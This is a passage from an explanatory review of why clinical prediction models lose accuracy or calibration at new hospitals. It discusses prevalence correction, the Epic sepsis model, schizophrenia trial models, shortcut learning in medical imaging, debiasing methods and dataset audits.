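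The most damaging shift is a change in the relation between features and outcome, so that patients with identical records have different risks at different hospitals. This happens if one hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the other doesn't, or whenever a shortcut, such as inferring illness from the use of a portable scanner, stops working. No general formula can correct it because the old data contain no information about the new relation, so developers need outcomes from the new hospital's patients.

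### Correcting for a different prevalence

The prevalence correction uses odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk. For a diagnostic model, the odds that a patient has the disease are the product of two numbers:

odds of disease = prevalence odds × (frequency of her features among people with the disease / frequency among people without it)

If only the prevalence differs at the new hospital, only the first number changes. Developers therefore multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

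new odds = old odds × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the prevalence in the training data and p₂ the prevalence at the new hospital.

Suppose a model trained at 30% prevalence predicts a 20% risk for a patient at a new clinic, where the prevalence is 3%. Her predicted odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The prevalence odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 in the training data and 0.03/0.97 = 0.031 in the clinic, so the ratio of clinic to training odds is 0.072. Her corrected odds are 0.25 × 0.072 = 0.018, which is a risk of about 1.8%. A doctor who relied on the uncorrected figure would overestimate her risk elevenfold. In a logistic regression, the correction is to add the natural logarithm of the ratio, −2.63, to the constant.

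The correction assumes that people with the disease have the same distribution of features in both places, and that people without it do too. This assumption often fails. A family doctor may see a patient on the second day of pneumonia, while a hospital doctor may see one on the sixth, when the signs are clearer. Van Amsterdam notes that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence, which researchers call the spectrum effect.

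Developers need to know why event rates differ before they apply the correction, because it can make good predictions worse. In the table above, 12% of the general practice's patients have an event, against 36.5% of the specialist clinic's. A developer who saw only those two rates might apply the formula, which would multiply every patient's predicted odds by 4.2 and turn a correct risk of 40% into 74%. This would be a mistake because the model's predictions already reflected the higher event rate, since its inputs showed that the clinic's patients were sicker.

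Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory using 1,170 external validations of 342 published cardiovascular disease models. If the theory is right, AUC should change more between hospitals for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration, so the prediction about calibration remains untested. The division into diagnosis and prognosis is also crude, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. Many diagnostic models include age, which is a cause of disease rather than a sign of it.

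### Five trials of schizophrenia drugs

The most careful comparison of internal and external performance tested predictions of whether patients with schizophrenia would improve on medication. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with placebo. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Of the 1,962 patients at 194 sites, 1,513 had a symptom score both at the start and after four weeks.

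The five trials should have been well suited to testing whether a model transfers. One drug company had funded them all, and every trial used the same symptom scale and collected similar data on each patient. The researchers had also registered their design and outcome measure in 2016, before they received the data, which limited their freedom to search for a striking result.

For each trial, the researchers built a model that predicted remission at four weeks from 217 predictors. These covered age, sex, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and the treatment the patient received. They fitted the models with elastic net regression, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and used cross-validation to compare 400 combinations of the penalty's overall strength and the balance between its two parts.

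They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Patients used for testing | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Left-out patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
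| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting, since the left-out patients came from the same trial as the training patients. The further fall from 0.60 to 0.54 is the loss in transfer. Overfitting therefore caused about twice as large a drop as the move to another trial, although readers often cite this study as evidence about transfer alone. This split is approximate because the researchers chose the best of 400 penalty settings by the same cross-validation that produced the 0.60. That figure may therefore be slightly too high, and some of the apparent loss in transfer may be overfitting.

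Overfitting on this scale is unsurprising, because the largest trial had 153 remissions and the trial of older adults had only 24. No model had even one event per predictor, and the traditional rule is ten. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud says the drop suggests that the models learned the idiosyncrasies of small datasets. He compares such studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors know not to get excited about.

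Poor calibration may partly explain the poor results outside the trial, but it is unlikely to explain everything. Remission rates ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial, so a model from one trial might put too many patients in another above its cut-off. This can lower balanced accuracy even if the model ranks patients well. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they predicted the percentage change in symptoms, which involves no cut-off. They also found it with random forests, which overfitted the training patients even more.

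Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure to transfer:

- Patients may differ too much between trials. Schizophrenia is a broad diagnosis, and a model trained on people in their first episode has no data on someone who has been ill for twenty years.
- The trials may have lacked the right data, or enough of it. They recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances, for example, which have predicted outcomes in earlier work on first episodes.
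- Outcomes may depend on the context. Each trial had its own way of recruiting and treating patients, and because these things are the same for everyone within a trial, no model trained on that trial can take them into account.

The evidence for the first reason is weak, since models failed even between the most similar trials. The three pairs that beat chance all came from the adult trials, but this didn't hold consistently under other definitions of improvement. Context may matter, but these were standardised trials run by large organisations, and they differ far less from each other than ordinary hospitals do. The second reason fits the figures best. The models' balanced accuracy was only 0.60 on new patients from the same trial, so they had little accuracy to lose. Training on four trials should have reduced overfitting and exposed the model to more variety, but it still gave only 0.54.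 That would be expected if the 217 predictors contain little information about who gets better.

### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike the trial models, the Epic Systems sepsis model was used on patients. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. That version was a penalised logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100.

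Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for this version of its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the independent evaluations of the same version, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). At the University of Michigan in 2021, the AUC was 0.63. At the cut-off used there, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

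The average hides large differences between hospitals. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. This is probably because hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have many other very ill patients, who are hard to tell apart from those with sepsis. Prevalence alone can't have caused the low values, because AUC doesn't depend on it.

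Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give likely reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors give these when they already suspect an infection, and some hospitals prescribe them more freely than others. Some evaluations also relied on labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis.

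In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses boosted decision trees and which a hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had done this. The software still calculated the old scores in the background, so they could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

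| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The cut-offs matter most to a hospital that wants to copy another's settings. Even after local adjustment, a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and its staff would have had no reason to doubt the cut-off.

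Differences between patients probably explain much of the variation in AUC. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis is easier to predict when it starts outside the hospital than when it develops during a stay. They also note that Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres with complicated cases. At Emory and MetroHealth, half the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, and such patients are easy to rank below those with sepsis. Long stays also give the model more opportunities to raise a false alarm. It scored the typical patient 93 times at Michigan, compared with 11 times at MetroHealth.

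Hospital routine also affects the results. The new version gives no reliable score during the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model would be less useful at a hospital with a slow laboratory, even if its patients were identical to Emory's.

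These results are much better than those of the first version, but they don't show that the model transfers. Every site had adjusted it, so Wong and colleagues can't say how it would perform without adjustment. Epic also changed the method and the design at the same time, so they can't separate the benefit of local adjustment from the benefit of a better model. The figures may also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

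According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How much do other models lose?

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies on predicting sudden kidney failure in intensive care. Fourteen of them tested a model on outside data, and in those tests the AUC was often lower by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. They report that the drop was common in models trained at a single centre, and suggest that differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding and clinical routine caused it.

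Individual results vary much more than that summary implies. One model's AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.656, while another's fell only from 0.902 to 0.889. A neural network scored 0.799 internally, then 0.763 on one outside dataset and 0.676 on a second, so a single external result would have been misleading. A few models even improved, including one that rose from 0.733 to 0.781. A higher AUC may only mean that the new patients were easier to rank, as the specialist clinic example shows.

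The move to another hospital explains only part of the typical drop. In 37 of the 47 studies, the developers compared several models, and the review lists the AUC of the best one, which luck probably raised somewhat.

*External Validation of Prediction Models for Surgical Complications* (2023), a Dutch study by Sweerts, Dekkers and colleagues, tested four models for people having a first hip or knee replacement. The researchers had developed the models at an academic hospital and tested them on 2,614 patients at a non-academic one.

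| Complication | AUC, original hospital | AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Bleeding after surgery | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Infection of the wound | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Nerve damage | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Only the delirium model held up. It has three inputs:

z = −14.307 + 0.127 × age + 0.348 × heart disease + 0.898 × disease of the central nervous system

The formula gives a healthy 60-year-old a risk of 0.1% and a healthy 80-year-old a risk of 1.6%, or 5.2% if the older patient has both diseases. Age affects the prediction most. It is strongly related to delirium, and every hospital records it the same way. Even so, the predicted risks were too low over much of the range, so the model ranked patients better than it estimated their risks.

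Sweerts and colleagues attribute the other failures to differences between academic and non-academic patients, but the records may also have contributed. The infection model uses data on smoking, immune disorders, diabetes, liver disease and painkillers, and some of this information was in doctors' free-text notes. The researchers searched the notes with software and counted any disease that wasn't mentioned as absent. When they checked 100 records by hand, the two methods agreed very well on coded entries (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but only moderately on free text (0.55). The infection formula also multiplies the odds by more than ten for liver disease, a weight so large that it may be based on only a few patients.

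Models with simple inputs can also transfer poorly. The nerve damage model used only age, sex, smoking and hip malformation, yet its performance dropped more than that of any other model. Nerve damage is rare, with an average predicted risk of 0.3%, so the model's original weights may have mostly reflected chance, and its score of 0.57 at the new hospital is also uncertain.

### Good ranking with the wrong risks

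Some models keep their AUC in a new place but predict patients' risks inaccurately. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, describes a 2019 test of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, a British score that estimates the risk of dying after non-cardiac surgery. In 360,140 New Zealand patients, the AUC was 0.906, but the predicted risks did not match the death rates well. If the patients ranged from healthy people having minor operations to frail people having major ones, the high AUC is less impressive, because almost any sensible score could tell those groups apart.

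This result is the reverse of what van Amsterdam's theory predicts for prognosis, where calibration should hold and the AUC should change. The theory assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk everywhere, which may not be true of surgery in two countries. If care after an operation is better in the new country, or has improved since the British team collected its data, most patients will have a lower risk than the score predicts, but their ranking by risk will stay much the same. Van Amsterdam notes that calibration can fail when something outside the model changes. In the simplest case, developers could repair the score by changing its constant, as in the prevalence correction, but they would need local death rates to calculate the change.

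A Dutch model for recognising sepsis in family doctors' patients had a similar problem when its developers tested it on hospital patients. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports that a simplified version had an AUC of 0.80 among 440 patients at a teaching hospital, but that there were 1.4 times as many cases as it predicted. A doctor there could have used it to decide whom to examine first, but not to reassure a patient whose predicted risk was low. At a second hospital the AUC was 0.70. The two hospitals' datasets used different official definitions of sepsis, which may account for part of the gap.

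### What do the successful models have in common?

One of the best transfer results comes from two hospitals in Boston. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a logistic regression that identifies patients with heart failure from doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and prescriptions. They used 1,400 notes from each hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.927 when trained at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In the other direction, the AUC was 0.968, the same as in cross-validation on both hospitals combined.

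The weights show why the model worked. The largest are 2.39 for "CHF" and 1.89 for the full phrase, "congestive heart failure". "CHF father" has a weight of −1.15 and "no CHF" one of −0.72, because those words often describe a relative's illness or rule the disease out. Each note was labeled by whether its author had said that the patient had heart failure. The model therefore finds a diagnosis that a doctor has already written down, and doctors at both hospitals use the same words for it.

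That is useful to researchers who need to find thousands of patients with heart failure, but it is much easier than predicting who will develop the condition. The schizophrenia models had to predict an event four weeks ahead, using measurements only loosely related to it. The delirium model falls between these extremes, with one strong predictor that means the same thing everywhere. In both successes, the main inputs had a close and stable connection to the outcome, and the two hospitals recorded them in the same way.

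The second version of the Epic model suggests another approach, which is to adjust the model to each hospital's patients instead of expecting the original to fit. Success then depends on local data and work at every site.

Two models and one adjusted product are too few to establish a rule, and similarity between the hospitals could explain some of the success. Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's ranking and calibration both stay the same in a new place, the two places were probably too alike to test it properly. Sumsion and colleagues don't compare calibration between the hospitals, but both sets of notes came from large teaching hospitals in the same city, and 30% of the notes from one and 32% from the other were positive. A hospital where doctors usually write "HF" instead of "CHF" would be a harder test.

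## Do more data, pretrained models or special training methods solve the problem?

Adjusting a model at every hospital takes local data and work, so developers would rather fix the problem once, during training. They can collect more data, start from a pretrained model, or use a training method designed to stop the model from relying on spurious correlations.

### More patients and more hospitals

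More patients from the same hospital reduce overfitting but don't remove a shortcut. In the portable-scanner example, a logistic regression with the scanner as its only input gives the scanner a weight of 3.58. The 95% interval for that weight is 2.3 to 4.9 with 100 patients in hospital A's proportions, and 3.5 to 3.7 with 10,000. The right weight in hospital B is 0, so the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a weight that is wrong there.

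A model can do well on a large dataset and fail on data that lacks the spurious correlation it relied on. *SpurBreast* (2025) describes networks trained on breast MRI scans in which the diagnosis was correlated with the strength of the scanner's magnet. They were almost perfectly accurate in training and validation, but about 50% accurate on test scans without that correlation.

Adding patients from a second hospital may help because they bring different machines and routines, but it can also create a shortcut, as it did in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, where prevalence differed between the hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label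 they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks at both hospitals, which gave 108 comparisons.

In each comparison, the researchers split the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 comparisons (43%), even though the added images came from one of the two test hospitals. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered it in 51% of comparisons.

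They attribute the harm from extra data to the correlation between hospital and disease. In the MIMIC collection 6.8% of images show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection. A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut predicts pneumonia more readily for MIMIC images and less readily for NIH images. It will do better on MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, and worse on the other two groups. A network that had only become better at reading lungs should not get worse on any group. Of the 47 comparisons in which the extra data did harm, 37 had the pattern expected from a hospital shortcut.

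Extra data nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varies widely between the hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia, so a network gains less from identifying the hospital. Adding a hospital's data also tended to do more harm if the disease was rare there.

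The lowest group accuracy for pneumonia was typically only 0.16, so the networks misclassified most patients in that group at the cut-off they used. A lower cut-off might recover some of the missed cases, because images from a hospital with little pneumonia will tend to lower every predicted risk.

One remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy patients' records from one hospital until the disease is equally common in the data from both. Balancing beat plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 comparisons where pooling had not done harm, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data.

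Models built on medical records also vary in how much they gain from other hospitals' data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 training patients from each. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's patients to the training data raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01.

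To predict which hospitals' data would help, one study trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model from one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was weak (−0.30). Differences in age, sex and race did not predict the drop in performance. At one hospital, the AUC was 0.842 when the model was trained only on local patients, 0.855 when data from the three most similar hospitals were added, and 0.826 when data from the three least similar were added instead. Each test set had only 400 patients, perhaps 20 to 40 of whom died, so chance may account for part of these differences.

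Two studies suggest that outside data mainly make up for a shortage of local patients. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compared local and pooled training for 12 intensive care predictions at three health systems. Pooling gave only modest gains over a complete local dataset, and helped most when local data were scarce. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) describes a method for identifying which hospitals' data are most relevant to a new hospital. In simulations with clear differences between hospitals, the method beat ordinary pooling when developers had a small sample of patients from the new hospital, but not when they had none.

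### Pretrained models

A foundation model is pretrained on so many images that it might have learned to ignore differences between machines. Pathology is a good place to test this, because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines. Any change in the prediction must come from the scanning, not the patient.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, did this with 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners. The task was to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine which drugs will work. As is usual in pathology, they left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier, using 1,144 slides from two public collections. The foundation model converts each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the classifier makes its prediction from the embeddings.

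When the researchers plotted the embeddings, four of the five foundation models grouped slides by scanner rather than by specimen. The fifth, UNI, looked unaffected in the plot, but its predictions varied between scanners about as much as the others' did. The researchers measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of each specimen's outputs across the scanners by the absolute value of their mean, then averaging over all specimens.

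They then added a small network between the embeddings and the classifier. They trained it on 54 of the specimens to pull together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and push apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. They tested the whole system on 224 other specimens.

| Foundation model | AUC for EGFR, before / after alignment | Variability across scanners, before / after |
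|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 / 0.768 | 0.389 / 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 / 0.744 | 0.401 / 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 / 0.758 | 0.443 / 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 / 0.770 | 0.450 / 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 / 0.835 | 0.324 / 0.215 |

The scanner clearly affects the predictions, but the table is weaker evidence that it harms diagnosis. Phikon's variability fell by 69% and Gigapath's by only 8%, yet their AUCs rose by similar amounts (0.030 and 0.034), so less scanner bias can't fully explain the better AUCs. With 224 test specimens, chance may also have contributed, though all five AUCs went up. The variability figure doesn't measure how often a change of scanner would turn a positive result into a negative one.

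The method also requires a set of slides scanned on several machines. Training on three types of scanner improved agreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. Two similar scanners from the same manufacturer added little. This kind of alignment can't remove differences in staining, because every scan of a slide shows the same stain.

Performance losses between hospitals can be much larger than any in the table. *Predicting EGFR Mutation in LUAD from Histopathological Whole-Slide Images* (2025) tested an existing EGFR model, EAGLE, on slides from Indian patients. Its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.847 in the original study. Differences in the scanner, the staining, the patients or the mix of mutations could each have contributed. The paper's own model, which uses a pretrained foundation model, had an AUC of 0.933 on held-out slides from the same collection, so the slides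 in that collection did contain information that predicted the mutation.

*From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) compared several pretraining methods and datasets for chest X-rays, and none was consistently best across collection sites. Some networks did better on images from other collections than on images from the one they had trained on. But repeating the final training with a different random starting point changed the results more on images from other collections than on images from the training collection, so a developer who tests a single run may get a misleading result.

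Hospital signatures also persist in X-ray networks that start from pretrained weights. Compton and colleagues' networks had first learned to classify everyday photographs, and then to detect disease. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from their internal representations, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training data. As with race, this doesn't prove that the networks used the signature to predict disease. The signature is hard to crop out. A separate network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy, using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre.

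Developers also have to adapt a foundation model to their task, with little evidence on how to do it. Phuntsho and colleagues found 473 studies with controlled comparisons, and no adaptation method consistently ranked above the others. Only 10 of the 705 studies in their full review reported calibration or uncertainty.

### Training against a known shortcut

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can change the training to discourage it.

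Reweighting by group is the simplest method. In hospital A, 160 pneumonia patients had a portable X-ray instead of the expected 48, so each counts as 48/160, or 0.3 of a patient. Only 40 had a fixed-scanner X-ray instead of the expected 152, so each counts as 3.8 patients. After the same adjustment for people without pneumonia, the disease is equally common on both machines, and the scanner no longer helps to predict it. Rebalancing has a similar effect by copying patients from rare groups or dropping them from common ones. Both methods require developers to know which scanner took each image. The model also depends heavily on those 40 patients, which brings back the risk of overfitting.

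Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, uses the same group labels but sets no fixed weights. It minimises the highest average error in any group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients. As training goes on, it keeps shifting weight to the group the model handles worst, such as pneumonia patients on the fixed scanner.

Special training methods don't always help. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four American medical centres to predict which antibiotics would work against a patient's infection. At one centre, worst-group training with the hospital as the group had a median AUC of 0.711, against 0.720 for ordinary pooled training. Adding the hospital's identity as an input changed the median by less than 0.001. Perhaps the hospital's identity was of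 little use for prediction, in which case there was no shortcut to remove, or perhaps the model could already infer it from other inputs.

A more ambitious method removes the confounder from the network's internal representation. In the adversarial version, one classifier predicts the disease from the representation and another predicts the confounder. The network minimises

(error on the disease) − λ × (error on the confounder)

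so it learns a representation that helps the disease classifier and defeats the other one. The number λ sets how much the second goal matters. A related approach splits the representation into one part for the disease and one for the confounder, and adds a penalty when the parts are statistically dependent. Both approaches need the confounder's value for the training images.

Distillation from a specialist model needs fewer labels. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) first train a "teacher" network on a small, hand-picked set of images without the shortcut, then train a "student" on the full dataset. The student is trained to predict the correct diagnosis and to match the teacher's probabilities, both in its final output and at intermediate layers. If a chest drain starts to make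 the student more confident, for example, its probabilities will move away from those of the teacher, which never learned to use drains.

Boland and colleagues note that hospitals record details such as scanner settings inconsistently, so labels for every image are often unrealistic. But somebody still has to choose the teacher model's images, and those could also contain a shortcut that nobody noticed. The teacher may also overfit because it has so few images, though Boland and colleagues found that a small teacher, which is less likely to overfit, could guide a larger student.

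### How well do these methods work?

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with several ways of removing the confounder. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. They chose the training images so that 95% showed either men with fluid or women without it. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the confounder. The third task used handwritten digits.

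They tested each network on one set of images with no link between disease and confounder, and on another with the link reversed, so that 95% of the X-rays showed women with fluid or men without it. A network that relies on the patient's sex will do very badly on the reversed set.

| Training method | Fluid, no link / reversed | Drusen, no link / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
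| Rebalancing | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Splitting, distance correlation | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| The same with rebalancing | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Splitting, mutual information | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Splitting, maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.82 |

The figures are AUCs, and the three splitting methods differ in how they measure dependence. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance and took about 2 minutes to train, compared with 52 minutes for mutual information. The more complex methods had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans.

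Maximum mean discrepancy may have done badly because, as Müller and Berens define it, it measures how much the distributions of the two parts differ. Two identical parts have the same distribution, so the penalty can be zero even when each part contains all the information in the other.

The networks also differed in how much information about the patient's sex remained in the part of the representation meant for disease. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could read sex from that part with 85% accuracy. Rebalancing reduced this to 67%, and the mutual information method reduced it to 52%, which is close to guessing. These two methods had almost the same AUC, so the rebalanced network seems to have kept some information about sex without relying on it much.

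A 95% link is extreme, and most of the benefit disappeared when Müller and Berens weakened it. On the digits, no method helped much until the link reached about 85%. They justify the stronger link by citing the covid-19 X-ray collections, where an image's source almost determined its label.

Real data may also contain several shortcuts, and a network can switch to another when training blocks the first. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell younger people from older ones by their brain scans, using training data in which sex and scan source were both linked to age. Ordinary training gave 96.3% accuracy on scans with the same links and 27.2% when the links were reversed. An earlier method that removes only one confounder reached 45.7% on the reversed scans, still worse than guessing. The new method, which removes both, scored 84.2% on scans with the same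 links and 82.8% on the reversed scans. Rebalancing the training set scored 91.8% and 81.9%, but more than tripled its size.

A developer who tested only on scans like those used in training would have picked the uncorrected network, which scored 12 points higher than the new method on those scans. Successful correction can look like a loss of accuracy until someone tests the model on data where the shortcut fails.

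### When the attribute matters medically

Some of that lost accuracy may come from discarding real medical information. Boland and colleagues object that methods for separating out a confounder assume it is irrelevant to the task, which may not be true. For example, in one experiment Fay and colleagues treat age as a confounder for fluid around the lungs, but age affects the risk of many diseases.

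Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, the two groups are the same size, and a certain sign on the X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by five at any age. An older patient with the sign has a 56% risk and a younger one has a 9% risk. A model that has to ignore age would give both 38%. Doctors would undertreat the older patient and overtreat the younger one.

This is less of a problem when the attribute is on the patient's chart. Developers could train the image model to ignore age, then combine its output with age in a separate formula that uses local disease rates. Doctors could see how much age contributed, and change that part if their hospital's rates were different. This isn't possible for an attribute that exists only in the image, such as how frail a patient looks, so developers have to judge whether its link with the disease will hold elsewhere.

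### Do corrections survive at another hospital?

The experiments by Müller and Berens and by Fay and colleagues don't show whether these methods work at a new hospital. Their test images came from the same collections as their training images, so only the deliberately introduced correlation changed, while the scanners and the patients' other characteristics stayed much the same. Correcting a model for sex at one hospital does not correct it for a different scanner at another.

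Boland and colleagues tested their student networks on outside data, and in many cases these performed about as well as networks trained on data without the shortcut. This is encouraging, but the researchers had added the shortcuts to the training data themselves, so they knew which images were safe to train the teacher network on. Even a network that doesn't use the planted shortcut may lose accuracy at a new hospital for other reasons.

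In the antibiotic study, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested a more modest correction. They trained models on three of the medical centres, applied them to the fourth, and adjusted the predicted risks to the local rate of resistance, using the prevalence formula from the previous section. Across 20 combinations of model and hospital, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.044 to 0.033, and calibration improved in 15. Where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the gap fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

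A hospital can make this adjustment with a single local figure and no retraining, but the adjustment can't correct how the model ranks patients. The AUC for vancomycin, a common antibiotic, fell from 0.838 to 0.738 when a model trained only on Stanford's patients was used at a hospital in North Carolina.

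## How can a shortcut be found before a model is deployed?

Most of the training methods in the previous section work only if developers already know what the shortcut is. Several tests can help them find it while they still have data from only one source. The first needs no finished model, so a team would run the tests in roughly this order:

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
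| Audit the dataset | Recorded attributes, such as scanner and age | Anything nobody recorded |
| Train a baseline that should fail | Inputs without the medical content | Cues in the part removed |
| Vary how strongly the model encodes an attribute | The attribute for every patient, and many retrained models | Shortcuts that affect all groups equally |
| Edit the suspected cue | A way to change the cue and nothing else | Cues spread over the whole input |
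| Compare patients with and without the cue | Labels for the cue in the test set | Subgroups nobody thought of |
| Train on shuffled data | Only the original dataset | Cues that depend on shape or position |

### Which recorded attributes could become shortcuts?

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present G-AUDIT, a procedure that measures how strongly each recorded attribute is associated with the diagnosis and how easily a model can read it from the input. The team comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The audit has four steps:

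1. List the recorded attributes. Include facts about data collection, such as hospital and year, as well as facts about the patient.
2. Calculate each attribute's utility, which is how much it reveals about the label. This step uses only the records, not the images.
3. Measure each attribute's detectability. Train networks to predict the attribute from the image, using cross-validation so that every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. Then calculate how much the predictions reveal about the true attribute.
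4. Rank the attributes. Those that score high on both measures are the likeliest shortcuts.

Utility is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In hospital A from the first section, where 20% of patients have pneumonia, H(Y) is 0.72 bits. Knowing which scanner took the X-ray reduces it to 0.45 bits, so the scanner removes 38% of the uncertainty. In hospital B it removes none. (G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of categories an attribute has.)

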